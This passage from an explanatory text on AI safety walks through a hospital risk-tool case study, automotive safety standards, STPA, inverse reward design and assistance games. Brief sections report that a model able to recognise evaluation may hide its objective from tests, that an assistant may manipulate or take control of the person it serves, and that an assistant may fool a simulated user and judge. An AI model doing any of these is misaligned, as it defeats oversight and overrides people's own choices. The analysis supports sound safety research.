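A monitor for distribution shift could have given a much earlier warning, because it needs no outcome data. If 20 per cent of the training records lacked a lactate result and 60 per cent of the surgical records do, a sample of 400 patients is enough to detect the difference, since the standard error is about 2 percentage points. But because it checks only inputs, the monitor will miss a change in the correct answers and raise alarms about harmless changes.

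A trial at the new site measures errors directly, but it needs enough seriously ill patients. If there are 30 and the tool catches 18, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere between about 42 and 78 per cent. The alerts can also distort the comparison. When a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient recovers on the ward, the alert looks like a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians, but a hospital that believes its tool works will not want to hide the scores for long.

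Normal operation may never reveal which world model a system has. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows treatment A succeeds for 60 per cent of its usual patients and treatment B for 40 per cent. The AI then meets patients who also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well, but one predicts success rates of 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B in these new patients, while the other predicts 40 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. An observer who knows the AI's goal and everything it has done so far still cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Testing it on a simulated patient who takes the drug would show the choice.

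### Checking the objective

The hospital still has 90 missed patients to explain. Staff treated 70 of them on the ward instead of transferring them to intensive care, sometimes because no bed was free. The tool had correctly predicted that these 70 would not be transferred. But the hospital wanted to know who was about to become dangerously ill, so transfer was the wrong target to predict.

The other 20 did go to intensive care. They were among about 1,000 patients to whom the repaired tool gave a 2 per cent chance of transfer. If the tool is accurate, about 20 patients in a group that size will be transferred, so some misses involve no error.

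One can test the world model by comparing its predictions with the training target, and test the objective by comparing them with an outcome people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues did both and found that a program predicted costs accurately but not health. The hospital therefore retrains its tool to predict a need for urgent treatment and sets the threshold to keep the number of alerts the same. The new version catches 55 of the 70 patients, though it misses 5 whom the repaired version would have caught.

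The new measure is also a proxy, and it gradually becomes less useful as a check. If developers try 20 versions of the tool and keep the one that does best on the new measure, that measure has become part of the objective.

People can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure. Senior nurses review the 100 highest scores and reject 30 because, although the predictions were correct, the alerts were useless for patients already booked into intensive care after planned heart surgery. If booked patients make up 1 per cent of all patients, a random sample of 100 would have contained only about one. Reviewing the highest scores is efficient because errors that raise scores are concentrated there, but it depends on reviewers who can recognise a bad result.

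Patients and their families should also have a say. They may know things the records omit, for example that they had been telling staff for hours that something was wrong. But people often don't know that a system has passed them over. The patients whom the cost-based program ranked too low had no reason to suspect it had ranked them.

These checks work less well on a system that can recognise a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can tell it is being evaluated, a limited number of behavioural tests may not identify its objective, even where inverse reinforcement learning would work on an ordinary agent.

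### Two standards for cars

The car industry has separate safety standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often cars are in situations where it could do so, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The most serious hazards require the strictest measures, including a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The standard also covers design faults such as coding mistakes, and recommends fault injection, which tests a system by deliberately introducing faults.

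ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. These can arise because the specification is incomplete, a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the conditions, or people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. ISO 26262 covers the hazard when a broken cable stops a camera from seeing a lorry, while ISO 21448 covers it when the camera works but the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to make known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

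This division is close to the one between execution errors and world-model errors, although coding mistakes and gaps in a specification can blur it. Objective errors fit less well because both standards are about physical injury. A car that always arrives late or does not serve a poor district could comply with both.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson harshly criticizes risk estimates that consider only malfunctions. Such estimates usually count random hardware failures, treat them as independent, and leave out accidents in which nothing failed. In nearly every accident Leveson has examined, the system's risk assessment had ruled that accident out. The Boeing 787's batteries show how far off an estimate can be. Fires were supposed to occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours, but there were two in the first 50,000. At the required rate, the chance of two fires that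 early would have been about 1 in 80,000.

### Analysing one valve

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from a control action and look for ways it could be dangerous, whether or not anything breaks. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* uses a chemical reactor as an example. A computer opens one valve to let in a catalyst and another to send cooling water through a condenser. The hazard is catalyst in the reactor while no water is flowing.

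The analysts take the command "open the water valve" and consider four ways in which it could lead to the hazard:

- The computer does not give the command, although the catalyst valve is open.
- The computer gives the command when it should not. This creates no hazard here, because extra cooling water is harmless in this respect.
- The computer gives the command too late, more than a set number of seconds after opening the catalyst valve.
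- The command stops too soon, before the water valve is fully open.

These lead to a safety requirement that the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens.

The analysts then look for ways the requirement could still be violated. The valve may stick after the computer sends the command, which is an execution error. The computer may record the valve as open because it sent the command, although no water is flowing, which is a world-model error. Or its program may put fast production ahead of cooling, which is an objective error. Each cause suggests a different safeguard. A flow meter, for example, would correct the computer's record of the valve but not change the program's priorities.

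Leveson reports that STPA found more routes to accidents than older methods in every comparison, and at lower cost, but she invented the method. STPA also depends on the hazards that analysts list at the start. If they never list "patients who need help go without it" as a loss, the analysis will not find it.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers can build a system to allow for errors in its objective from the start, instead of looking for them afterwards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot's designer has in mind only grass, dirt and a target to reach, but the robot then meets lava, which the reward function does not mention.

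Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of ground, with weights w. The robot works out the features φ that its written reward would produce in the training environment. The probability of w is then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the robot thinks the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. There was no lava in training, so every weight on lava fits the written reward equally well.

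Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely, and a shortcut through the lava saves 4 points. The shortcut is worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for the worst plausible weight instead. The shortcut is then worth −6, so the robot goes around the lava.

In the simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of ground. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and the target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The same caution that protects the robot from lava would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers make random mistakes, not systematic ones.

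### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine is rewarded for serving the person's actual goal, not for getting a high rating, so it benefits from watching, asking and accepting corrections. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind for Minecraft. It helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, though there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

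In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, so when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

To interpret such actions, the assistant needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. After three minutes, real players working alone had built 25 per cent of the house. Models that assumed nearly optimal play built about 80 per cent, and models that only imitated human data built 8 to 10 per cent. Models that combined imitation with planning built 25 to 26 per cent and generally produced the best assistants.

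The main objection is that a machine's uncertainty about the goal gives little protection if its model of the person is wrong. Suppose a machine gives equal odds to a user wanting A or B, and assumes that people pick what they want 90 per cent of the time. The user wants B but always clicks the top option, which is A. After five clicks, the machine calculates odds of 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of A. It is now almost certain of the wrong goal, so it has no reason to ask the user.

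The machine does much better if it allows a 20 per cent chance that the user always clicks the top option. The same five clicks then favour A by only about 3.4 to 1, and asking the user is still worthwhile. But this works only because the designer thought to include that habit in the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the more troubling possibility that a machine serving a person's inferred goals, when it sees the person pursuing them badly, can often achieve them better by taking control or changing the person's behavior. Whether that is help or manipulation depends on what the person really wants, which a machine with a wrong model of the person may misjudge.

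There are computational limits too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that in a repeated version of the game, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable result in the long run, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions fast enough for practical use in problems where one action by the person can resolve the machine's uncertainty. Its method relies on people choosing their actions partly to inform the machine, which is another assumption about how they express their wishes.

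Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the user's hidden task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would then gain nothing unless it also fooled the judge. But the judge would itself be a reward model, with the same risk of over-optimisation as any other.
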